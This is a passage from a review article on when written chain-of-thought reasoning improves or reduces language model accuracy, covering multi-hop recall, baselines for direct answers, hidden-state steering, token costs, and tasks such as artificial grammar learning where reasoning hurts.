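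GPT-4o's direct score was 84.5% when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The overall score of 7.6% reflects the mix of questions as much as the model's ability, since 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. Yang and colleagues suggest that training texts mention related facts about countries together more often. They also examined the internal states of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and found that it formed a recognizable representation of the bridge more often for countries than for years.

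All the training text of OLMo 7B, an open model, can be searched in the order used for training. Among 110 suitable questions whose single facts OLMo could recall at some point, it answered 13 directly at some stage of training. In 12 of these, it learned the single facts first and the combination afterwards, without training on any text that contained the starting name and the answer together. So ordinary pretraining can produce real two-hop answers, though in this model it did so rarely.

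### How far newer models get

By January 2026, the best models could answer many two-hop questions directly. A harder set of questions linked unrelated facts through numbers, for example by asking which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. Without writing out steps, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler tokens.

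| Model | Filler | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | none | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |

Filler tokens don't add layers, so at least some of the failures without filler had a cause other than too few layers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler did. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Lack of knowledge explains little of this, at least for Anthropic's models, because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly with reasoning on.

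The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. The test started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. But the requests went through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which might sometimes have dropped the reasoning and passed on only the answer, and that would make the scores too high. However, the test limited replies to 20 tokens and Gemini failed on four-hop questions, both of which suggest that it wasn't using hidden reasoning.

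The choice of facts affects scores here too. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after the inventor. Harder versions describe Belgrade indirectly, which adds links to the start of the chain. The table compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using 20 or 50 attempts per question.

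| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The prompt told both models to give the answer in their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. The test had only 24 questions, written by hand, so it shows that Astra can follow such chains but not how often it would on a broader test. When the prompt supplies the facts, Astra can follow chains of ten links without error.

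Astra reportedly passes its internal state through some of its layers more than once, as in the repair that worked for small transformers. This might explain the improvement, but Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, so we can't tell from comparing them whether this is the cause.

Direct answering has also improved on other tasks. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. For each model, they estimated how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time without written steps. This time has doubled about once a year since 2019 (95% confidence interval for the doubling time: 167 to 691 days) and reached about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Some of the human times are themselves estimates by a language model. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves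 too few hard tasks to measure it well. Rough estimates put Astra's time at 15 to 40 minutes, but they assume that it would fail completely on a set of longer tasks it hasn't been tested on.

### Facts that rarely appear together

The explanations so far concern the network's layers, but Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, looked at the training data. Their example is the question of what the climate is like in France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages on countries seldom describe the climate of the capital. A model trained on these pages has therefore seen each link many times but rarely the whole chain. If it writes "Paris" first, each step repeats a connection it has seen often.

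A small example with probabilities shows what the written step adds. Suppose that A, B and C are each either 0 or 1, that A affects B and B affects C, and that A has no other influence on C. B is 1 in 90% of cases when A is 1, and in 20% when A is 0. C is 1 in 80% of cases when B is 1, and in 10% when B is 0. The right estimate for C when A is 1 comes from adding up the two possible values of B:

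*P*(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

When A is 0, the same calculation gives 0.24. A model that has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C, can learn all the numbers in this calculation. If it has to estimate C directly from A, it can only use how often C is 1 overall, which is 48.5% if A is 0 and 1 equally often. It would therefore give about the same estimate for both values of A.

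Prystawski and colleagues tested this with ten networks of 100 such variables, training a separate small transformer on a million samples from each network. Each sample showed only a cluster of neighboring variables, and the clusters overlapped. The researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from appearing in the same sample, then asked the model to predict one member of a pair from the other.

With this training, predictions were much more accurate when the model first generated values for variables in between. The model did about as well when it chose these variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help. Each run picks a single value for B, which in the small example would give an estimate of either 0.8 or 0.1, so the researchers averaged over ten runs.

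They then changed the training data to test whether the clusters were responsible. When samples showed nearly all the variables at once, intermediate steps brought no substantial gain. When the clusters came from a different network, variables seen together usually had little to do with each other, and the model didn't learn reliable links that it could chain. For strongly related pairs that appeared together in the original clusters, direct predictions were almost perfect.

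The researchers also proved a simple version of the result for a chain of variables in which training shows only neighboring pairs. Their idealized learner gives every value of an unseen combination the same probability, 1/*k* for *k* possible values. If it goes through the variables in between, its average estimate is

λ*p* + (1 − λ)/*k*,

where *p* is the true probability and λ lies between 0 and 1. The error is then only 1 − λ times as large as that of the direct estimate. The trained transformers fell back on overall frequencies instead of equal probabilities, as in the example with A and C, and the proof doesn't explain why.

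Clustered data also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained on clusters and allowed to use steps predicted the held-out pairs very closely after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw nearly all the variables together, including those pairs, needed more than three times as much training to predict them equally well without steps.

This account fits Llama's success with facts from the same document, and possibly GPT-4o's high score on questions about countries. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama sometimes connected a fictional person to the creator of a real programming language, although the two had never appeared together in its training data.

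## Where written steps raise accuracy: a review of 110 papers and a later re-measurement

Most of the tests described so far require intermediate results by design, so they can't show how much written steps help on ordinary tasks. To look for a general pattern, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. If a paper tried several prompts, the researchers used the best one for each method. They left out models fine-tuned for chain of thought, so the review covers prompting and not reasoning training.

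Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Symbolic tasks are those a program could solve by manipulating symbols, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph. Across the three categories, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9%, but only from 56.1% to 56.8% in all the others.

Some tasks outside the three categories also showed large gains, but many of them contained a symbolic problem. For example, one set of spatial navigation questions mostly requires counting steps in each direction. Explaining exceptions after the fact makes a pattern harder to disprove, so stronger evidence comes from the researchers' own tests of 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on 20 datasets.

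| Type of task | Direct answer | With written steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The mathematics average understates the gain on problems the models could solve, because it includes GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions. The models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, whether or not they wrote out steps. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, writing out steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 18.5% to 85.4%.

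In the last three categories, the researchers tested 182 combinations of a model and a dataset, and 59 showed a statistically significant gain. Of these, 26 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and its harder successor MMLU Pro. (Later work has found gains on simple factual questions too, which a later section covers.)

### The equals sign

To find out where the gains on MMLU came from, Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that predicted whether written steps would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Steps tended to help when the question or the model's written steps contained an equals sign, and checking for that sign predicted the benefit as well as a trained classifier did.

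About 10% of MMLU questions met this condition for GPT-4o, and they accounted for 2.4 of the 4.2 points it gained from written steps. Steps therefore raised its accuracy by about 23 points on the questions with an equals sign and by about 2 points on the rest. On MMLU Pro, where 44% of the questions met the condition, the gains were about 39 points and 1 point.

The share of the MMLU gain that came from these questions was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. Sprague and colleagues say in their introduction that the equals sign accounts for "as much as 95%" of the gain, which is the top of this range. On MMLU Pro, the share was above 79% for every model except Mistral 7B.

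The test also depends partly on what the model wrote. If two models answer the same question and only one writes an equation, the question counts as mathematical only for that model. The equals sign is therefore more useful for identifying what kind of work benefits from steps than for predicting which questions need them.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Written steps could help a model work out a method, carry it out, or both. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The method is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40.

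To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan first, as a Python program for mathematics and as formal statements for logic. In one version the model then gave the answer at once, in another it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third an external solver ran the plan. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini. GSM8K-Hard contains the GSM8K problems with larger numbers, and ContextHub and FOLIO test logic.

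| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, easier deductions | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then external solver | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

In mathematics, a written plan added only 5 to 7 points, and most of the gain came from carrying it out in writing. This fits the cipher experiment in which GPT-4 followed the right procedure but wrote asterisks instead of the decoded letters. A plan specifies what to compute but doesn't store any results for later forward passes to use. The plan alone helped much more on the ContextHub problems.

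The researchers conclude that chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a symbolic solver. The results support this for problems with large numbers and for ContextHub. On ordinary GSM8K problems, GPT-4o mini did slightly better writing the steps itself than using a solver. A solver reliably carries out a correct plan, but the model has to write that plan in the right format. On FOLIO, the solver did worse because it couldn't run a quarter of the model's plans.

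### Two ways to get a direct answer

The gain from chain of thought is the accuracy with written steps minus the accuracy of direct answers, so it depends on both. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly.

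They compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For the requested baseline, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they made the same request but also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model write at most 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. They tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, on competition problems from MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. They turned off reasoning mode in the models that had one.

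Many models reasoned even when asked for only the answer. One Qwen3 model, asked to divide 10 by a fraction and give only the result, began by explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. On average, 43% of responses to such requests on each of the two mathematics tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, this share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

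A long answer may only repeat the question, so the researchers had another language model check 2,525 of the answers for reasoning, and two people checked a sample of its judgments. Of the long answers, 63% on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard contained at least one real step towards the answer, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. Overall, the models reasoned without being asked in roughly 27%, 29% and 14% of their answers. Even when a more strongly worded prompt told them not to show working "under any circumstances", the models wrote long answers a third of the time.

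The most accurate model in the study, Alibaba's commercial Qwen4-Max, did this more than most. With its reasoning mode off, it wrote long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over the forced baseline (12.5 to 19.5).

A simple formula accounts for most of this difference. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, *F* its accuracy when forced to answer directly, and *w* the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the accuracy of the requested baseline is

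*R* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*,

and the gain over it is

*C* − *R* = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

Since *w* differs so much between models, the choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to benefit more. Suppose two models both score 90% with steps, but the first scores 30% and the second 50% when forced to answer directly. Their gains over the forced baseline are 60 and 40 points. If the first writes long answers to 80% of the questions when asked for the answer alone and the second never does, their gains over the requested baseline are 12 and 40 points. In the experiment, changing the baseline reversed the order of 20% of pairs of models on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these reversals involve models with nearly equal gains, but of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains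 differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 still changed order.

The forced baseline better measures what a model can do without written steps, but starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote out its working when asked for the answer alone, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began the reply for it. The requested baseline is the right comparison for a user who would otherwise just ask for a short answer. That user doesn't mind where the accuracy comes from, though the reply may be longer than expected.

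### Which earlier conclusions stand

The main finding of the 110-paper review holds under both baselines. Ariel and colleagues divided BIG-Bench Hard into symbolic and language tasks. Written steps helped more on the symbolic tasks than on the language tasks, by 14.5 points when measured against the requested baseline and 18.2 points against the forced one. If anything, unrequested reasoning had made the difference look smaller.

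Sprague and colleagues' own tests are also less exposed to the problem than most, although they asked for direct answers without enforcing them. The team recorded where the answer appeared in each reply, and with the direct prompts it began, on average, within about the first 60 characters. The papers they reviewed didn't necessarily check this, so the review's averages may understate the gains for models that reasoned unasked.

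Chain of thought raised accuracy by a median of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. It had made a very large difference for GPT-4o on the two-hop questions tested by Yang and colleagues, but there the model had to recall both facts from its parameters, while the HotpotQA prompts included the passages. Written steps seem to matter much less for combining facts when the facts are in the prompt.

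Claims about which models benefit most have weaker support. Kojima and colleagues reported that gains grow with model size. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight series, each made up of one developer's models that differ only in size. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. The corresponding counts were four and three on GSM8K, and six and eight on BIG-Bench Hard. Wei and colleagues found that written steps harm small models, but this rarely held in these newer models under either baseline. The smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series on any test.

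The new measurements also affect how to interpret a 2025 report by Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompting. The report found that asking for steps helps older and smaller models most and does almost nothing for dedicated reasoning models. But it got its direct answers by asking for them, so models that reason unasked had less to gain from a request for steps. The report's practical advice can still be right, because adding "think step by step" does little if the model already does so, but this doesn't mean the steps themselves have lost their value.

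However, direct answering has also improved. When forced to answer at once, Qwen4-Max solved 90.2% of a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, while GPT-4o solved 58.8% of the full test in Sprague and colleagues' direct condition. Part of the improvement may come from memory, since the GSM8K questions have been public since 2021, but written steps now add little to the best models' accuracy on school mathematics. They added 6.1 points for Qwen4-Max over the forced baseline.

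The choice of baseline can also change the measured effect of a different technique. Showing models five example questions with answers but no reasoning lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points under the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points under the forced one. The examples taught the models to answer briefly, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. Wei and colleagues used similar examples to get direct answers, which probably kept most unrequested reasoning out of their comparison.

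### A shorter route that depends on the right answer

The experiments described so far compare answering directly with writing ordinary reasoning steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) asked whether a model could reach the same accuracy with much less writing if it started from a better hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token at a particular layer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including GSM8K and most of BIG-Bench Hard.

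First, they let the model write a chain of thought and saved the hidden state of every token in it, at a layer near the end of the network. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the hidden state at the end of this prompt with one of the saved states. If the model gave the correct answer, they labeled the saved state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

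For each question, they averaged the recovering states to get *c*<sup>+</sup> and the failed states to get *c*<sup>−</sup>, and calculated a direction from the two:

*d* = *c*<sup>+</sup> − 0.5*c*<sup>−</sup>.

Finally, they ran the direct prompt again and turned its last hidden state to point along *d*, without changing its magnitude. The model then continued as usual.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
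|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt, turned along the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, turned along the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

With each question's own direction, both models wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 and 245 for chain of thought. They still wrote some steps. On GSM8K, Llama wrote 39 tokens, mostly bare calculations. On another arithmetic question, a model had answered −40 directly and 80 after a chain of thought. With the direction, it wrote four short lines and gave the right answer, 48.

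These results don't offer a way to answer new questions, because finding the directions requires knowing the right answer. The researchers used that answer to label every saved state, and each question took dozens or hundreds of trials. In effect, they tried many internal states and kept those that worked, while the ordinary chain of thought had only one attempt, so comparing 85% with 69% is unfair. In a true-or-false task, some of the directions might also do little more than push the model towards saying "true" or "false", whichever is correct.

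Two other results suggest that the labels reflect more than luck. A simple classifier could distinguish recovering from failed states on questions it wasn't trained on. Given one state of each kind, it would rank the recovering one higher about 84% of the time for Llama and 80% for Qwen. The model also wrote out correct intermediate calculations, which is hard to explain as an effect of pushing it towards a particular word.

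But nobody has yet found the directions without already knowing the correct answer. The average direction for a task brought no improvement, even on the questions used to compute it, and neither did a model that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained to predict the direction from the prompt. The study shows that these networks can reach a correct answer without a long chain of thought, but not that they could find the shorter way on their own.

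### What the steps cost

In the same experiments, Llama and Qwen wrote about one token per question when told to answer directly, and roughly 200 times as much with an ordinary chain of thought. Each token takes a separate forward pass, so the waiting time grows roughly in proportion. Providers also commonly charge by the token. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, a million questions would cost about $10 answered directly and between $2,000 and $2,500 with steps, plus the same cost in both cases for reading the questions.

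How much accuracy the extra tokens add depends on the task. Llama wrote 179 tokens per question on GSM8K and gained 76 points. It wrote 383 tokens on puzzles about the order of seven objects and gained 12 points, and 143 tokens on questions about whether a sports sentence is plausible and gained 5. In Sprague and colleagues' tests on common-sense questions, GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 characters before its answer with the direct prompt and 1,086 with chain of thought. Its accuracy was 87.3% with the direct prompt and 86.5% with chain of thought.

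Reasoning models usually write much more than this. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with their built-in reasoning mode on and allowed up to 30,720 tokens, ten times the limit for prompted chain of thought. The models averaged 85.5% on MATH-500, below the 90.2% they reached with reasoning mode off and a prompt that asked for steps, mainly because they failed to finish 13% of their answers within the limit and these counted as wrong. Models that usually finished did better with the reasoning mode. When the researchers cut the reasoning mode's output at 3,072 tokens, accuracy fell to 51.7%, slightly below the 53.3% the models scored when asked for the answer alone. A reasoning model with too small a token limit can thus write more than one that answers briefly and still be less accurate.

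Comparing chain of thought with direct answering is fairer when both use the same amount of computation. Sprague and colleagues point out that the computation used for one chain of thought could instead produce several direct answers to differently worded prompts, which a program could then combine. The gains they report don't account for this, so even the small improvements outside mathematics and logic might disappear if both methods used equal computation.

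*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports such a comparison for reasoning models. Its method, NoThinking, skips the reasoning section and goes straight to the response. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes how to do this for models that have no setting to turn reasoning off. The experimenter fills in the reasoning section with a sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and closes it before the model begins. NoThinking doesn't necessarily produce a direct answer, because the model can still write out a solution in its response, which could run to 10,000 tokens in the second paper. The comparison is mainly between a long exploratory trace and a more compact solution.

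On two tests of theorem proving, NoThinking matched full reasoning with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other tests, it was less accurate when neither method had a token limit, but it used far fewer tokens. With equal token budgets, the result depended on the budget and on how many attempts counted. NoThinking usually did better with one attempt and a small budget, although full reasoning did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With around 3,500 tokens, full reasoning did better on a single attempt.

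NoThinking scored higher at every budget when a question counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct. This measure, called pass@*k* for *k* attempts, suits problems where something can identify the correct attempt, such as a program that checks proofs. Single-attempt results are the better guide for ordinary questions, where the user has no such way to tell which of several answers is correct.

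### What a reader can learn from a trace

Readers can also check written steps, a benefit that accuracy figures don't capture. A wrong figure or a misread condition is visible in a trace, while a bare answer doesn't show where the mistake happened. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct trace. Sprague and colleagues reproduce a flawed trace from Llama 3.1 70B for a puzzle about scheduling students' reports, in which Robert and Olivia can't give theirs in the afternoon. The first two options break this rule, one by giving Robert an afternoon slot and the other by giving Olivia one. The model chose the right option, but it overlooked both violations and objected that George wasn't on the schedule for Tuesday, although no rule required him to be.

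A trace can also differ from what happens inside the network. In the golf tournament puzzle, a small model pushed towards a wrong answer wrote reasoning to support it, so the text did not show the real cause. Mehrafarin and Konstas looked at questions that a model got wrong both when answering directly and with a chain of thought. Directions taken from the hidden states of the failed chain led Llama to the right answer on 64% of these questions and Qwen on 70%. This suggests that the hidden states often contained useful information missing from the written conclusion, though the researchers could pick out those states only because they knew the answer.

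## Learning an artificial grammar, and other tasks where written steps make answers worse

On common-sense questions, written steps took a lot of extra computation and hardly changed accuracy. On some other tasks, they make a model's answers worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to predict which tasks these are. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, they chose six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and gave them to language models with and without a chain of thought.

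### Judging strings of letters

One of the six tasks is learning an artificial grammar, a network of states joined by arrows. In Liu and colleagues' version, each arrow carries a letter, so a path from the entrance to the exit spells out a string. Dienes, in *Artificial grammar learning*, gives XMMXM as an example. In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber showed people strings from such a grammar, told them only afterwards that the letters followed rules, and asked them to classify new strings. They classified about 60% to 80% correctly but found it very hard to state the rules. They may not have learned any rules. Dienes describes research suggesting that a string like MTTVT can seem right because it resembles one seen before, such as MTTXV, or because it contains familiar pairs of letters. Some later studies, but not all, found that people did worse when told to look for the rules.

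Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars at random. For each one, they showed the model 15 strings and asked whether a new string belonged with them. Half of the 44 new strings came from the grammar and half had one letter replaced, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows six of the eight models they tested both with and without written steps.

| Model | Direct answer | With written steps | Change in points |
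|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |

The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is between two different models. On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly, while the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. The models also differ in their training, so the gap can't be attributed to the written steps alone. But GPT-4o scored only 62.5% when it wrote out steps, apparently on the same problems, so most of the gap appears without changing the model. Having GPT-4o explore several lines of reasoning raised its score only to 64.6%.

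Liu and colleagues had predicted the drop because simple, general rules are easier to put into words than the many paths a grammar permits. A model that answers directly can compare the new string with all 15 examples at once, perhaps much as Dienes describes people doing, while a model that writes out its reasoning tends to need a rule it can state.

### Faces, vehicles and apartments

Writing out steps also lowered accuracy when the models had to recognize a face. Each model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All the people in a problem matched on seven features, including age group, eye color and hair type, so an ordinary description could not distinguish them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The other five models also did worse, although one drop was small enough to be chance.

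The third task shows more clearly how steps can mislead. The models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after every answer. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drove on glaciers or in jungles, indicated the right class for eight of the ten. The license plate identified every vehicle, and the earlier answers and feedback stayed in the prompt, so a model only had to look up the plate. Answering directly, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get all ten right. With steps it needed 12.5, even though the test stopped after 15. It did better with steps on the first pass, when it had nothing to look up, but then stayed at around eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the feature and ignoring the two exceptions.

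Steps did not consistently hurt on the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues give a different reason for each:

- People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first explain how both could be true. Most models were close to guessing without steps, so they had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements.
- People judge how far a glass of water can tilt better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Models have no experience of movement to draw on, and steps made no significant difference.
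- People who saw 48 facts about four apartments, each for about a second, chose worse after deliberating, probably because they couldn't remember them all. The models had every fact in the prompt. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95%.

Models match people less closely than this suggests. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at spotting contradictions when answering directly, lost about five points on two of the three sets of statements when it reasoned step by step. The 2024 version of Liu and colleagues' paper reported no negative effects on these three tasks, but the version published in 2025 calls the effects mixed. Still, psychology did help them find failures. They compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from the review by Sprague and colleagues, and found that steps lowered accuracy significantly more often, and by more, on the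 tasks taken from psychology.

### Inferring a rule from examples

In the grammar and vehicle tasks, the model has to learn from examples in its prompt. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested this kind of learning more widely, with 16 models and nine sets of problems. Each problem gives some inputs with their outputs and asks for the output of a new input. If [3, 8, 1] becomes [8] and [5, 2, 9] becomes [9], then [4, 7, 6] should become [7]. Other problems used colored grids or invented languages. Direct answers were right about 30% of the time, and answers with a chain of thought about 25%. The gap was widest on the grid and symbol puzzles, and it grew when the prompt contained more examples.

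The written steps may make answers worse by putting distance between the examples and the answer. In one test of this, models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. Placing the model's own reasoning before the examples made its answers much better than with ordinary chain of thought, but still worse than direct answers, so distance accounts for only part of the loss. On two of the problem sets, reciting irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did.

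The rest seems to come from the rules that the models write down. On two sets where the researchers could check the rule, models were better at applying the correct rule to a new input than at finding it from the examples. On one set, MiniSCAN, they found and correctly applied the rule in only 5.3% of cases, yet chain of thought produced the right answer in 16.7%, so they must often have reached the right answer despite a wrong rule in the trace. Among the correct answers, cases where the written rule failed but a direct answer succeeded were 3.6 times as common as the reverse on MiniSCAN and 7.5 times as common on the other set. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can pick up a pattern from examples without being able to state it, and that a badly stated rule then interferes.

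Reasoning models did not clearly avoid the problem. On a sample of three problem sets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, got 26.5% by answering directly with about a thirteenth as many tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 18.7%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later reasoning models are much better at such puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

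### One model with reasoning on and off

A cleaner test keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes only whether it reasons before answering. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In one story, Sophia puts a pepper in a blue bottle and leaves, and Lily later moves the pepper to a green pantry. Sophia should still believe it is in the bottle. The hardest questions in the HiToM test nest four such beliefs, asking what one person thinks another thinks, and so on. The ToMATO and ToMBench tests use conversations and a wider range of mental states.

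| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning hurt both models on ToMATO and helped both on ToMBench. On HiToM, it hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. The researchers read the traces behind wrong answers and found models losing track of who had seen what. For example, a model might conclude that Owen believes an object is in its latest place, although he left the room before anyone moved it there. In some traces, models also searched the answer options for one they could justify instead of following the story. Without the options, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on and fell by about five points with reasoning off.

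Gong and colleagues also conclude that long reasoning itself causes failure, because DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But they limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens, roughly that many characters of English, so many of these responses may have been cut off before giving an answer. This would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its accuracy to 70.6%. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest, and the limit might also have contributed to that drop if it included the model's hidden reasoning. The limit is less of a concern for the ToMATO results, since the errors there were less concentrated in long responses.

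Reasoning also has mixed effects on spelling tasks. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings read the same forwards and backwards. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four. All of this loss came from palindromes that the model rejected. It recognized 90.8% of them with reasoning off and 77.3% with it on. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same with reasoning on or off on the four easiest tasks.

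Larni and colleagues suggest that the traces distort decisions the model could already make, but they infer this from the scores, not from an analysis of the traces. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3.6 reasoned less carefully because the examples it saw showed questions followed immediately by answers. Ariel and colleagues found that such examples teach models to write less. This explanation would also fit the fact that reasoning helped when there were no examples.

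In other tests, too, the effect depended on the model and the question. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that reasoning hurt the weaker DeepSeek and Qwen models and helped the larger ones. Reasoning was least reliable on garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers misinterpret at first. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really meant, but on some simple physics questions it led models to abandon a correct first answer. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), removing the reasoning sometimes made Google's smaller Gemini Flash much more accurate, but consistently made Gemini Pro less accurate.

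### When reasoning goes on too long

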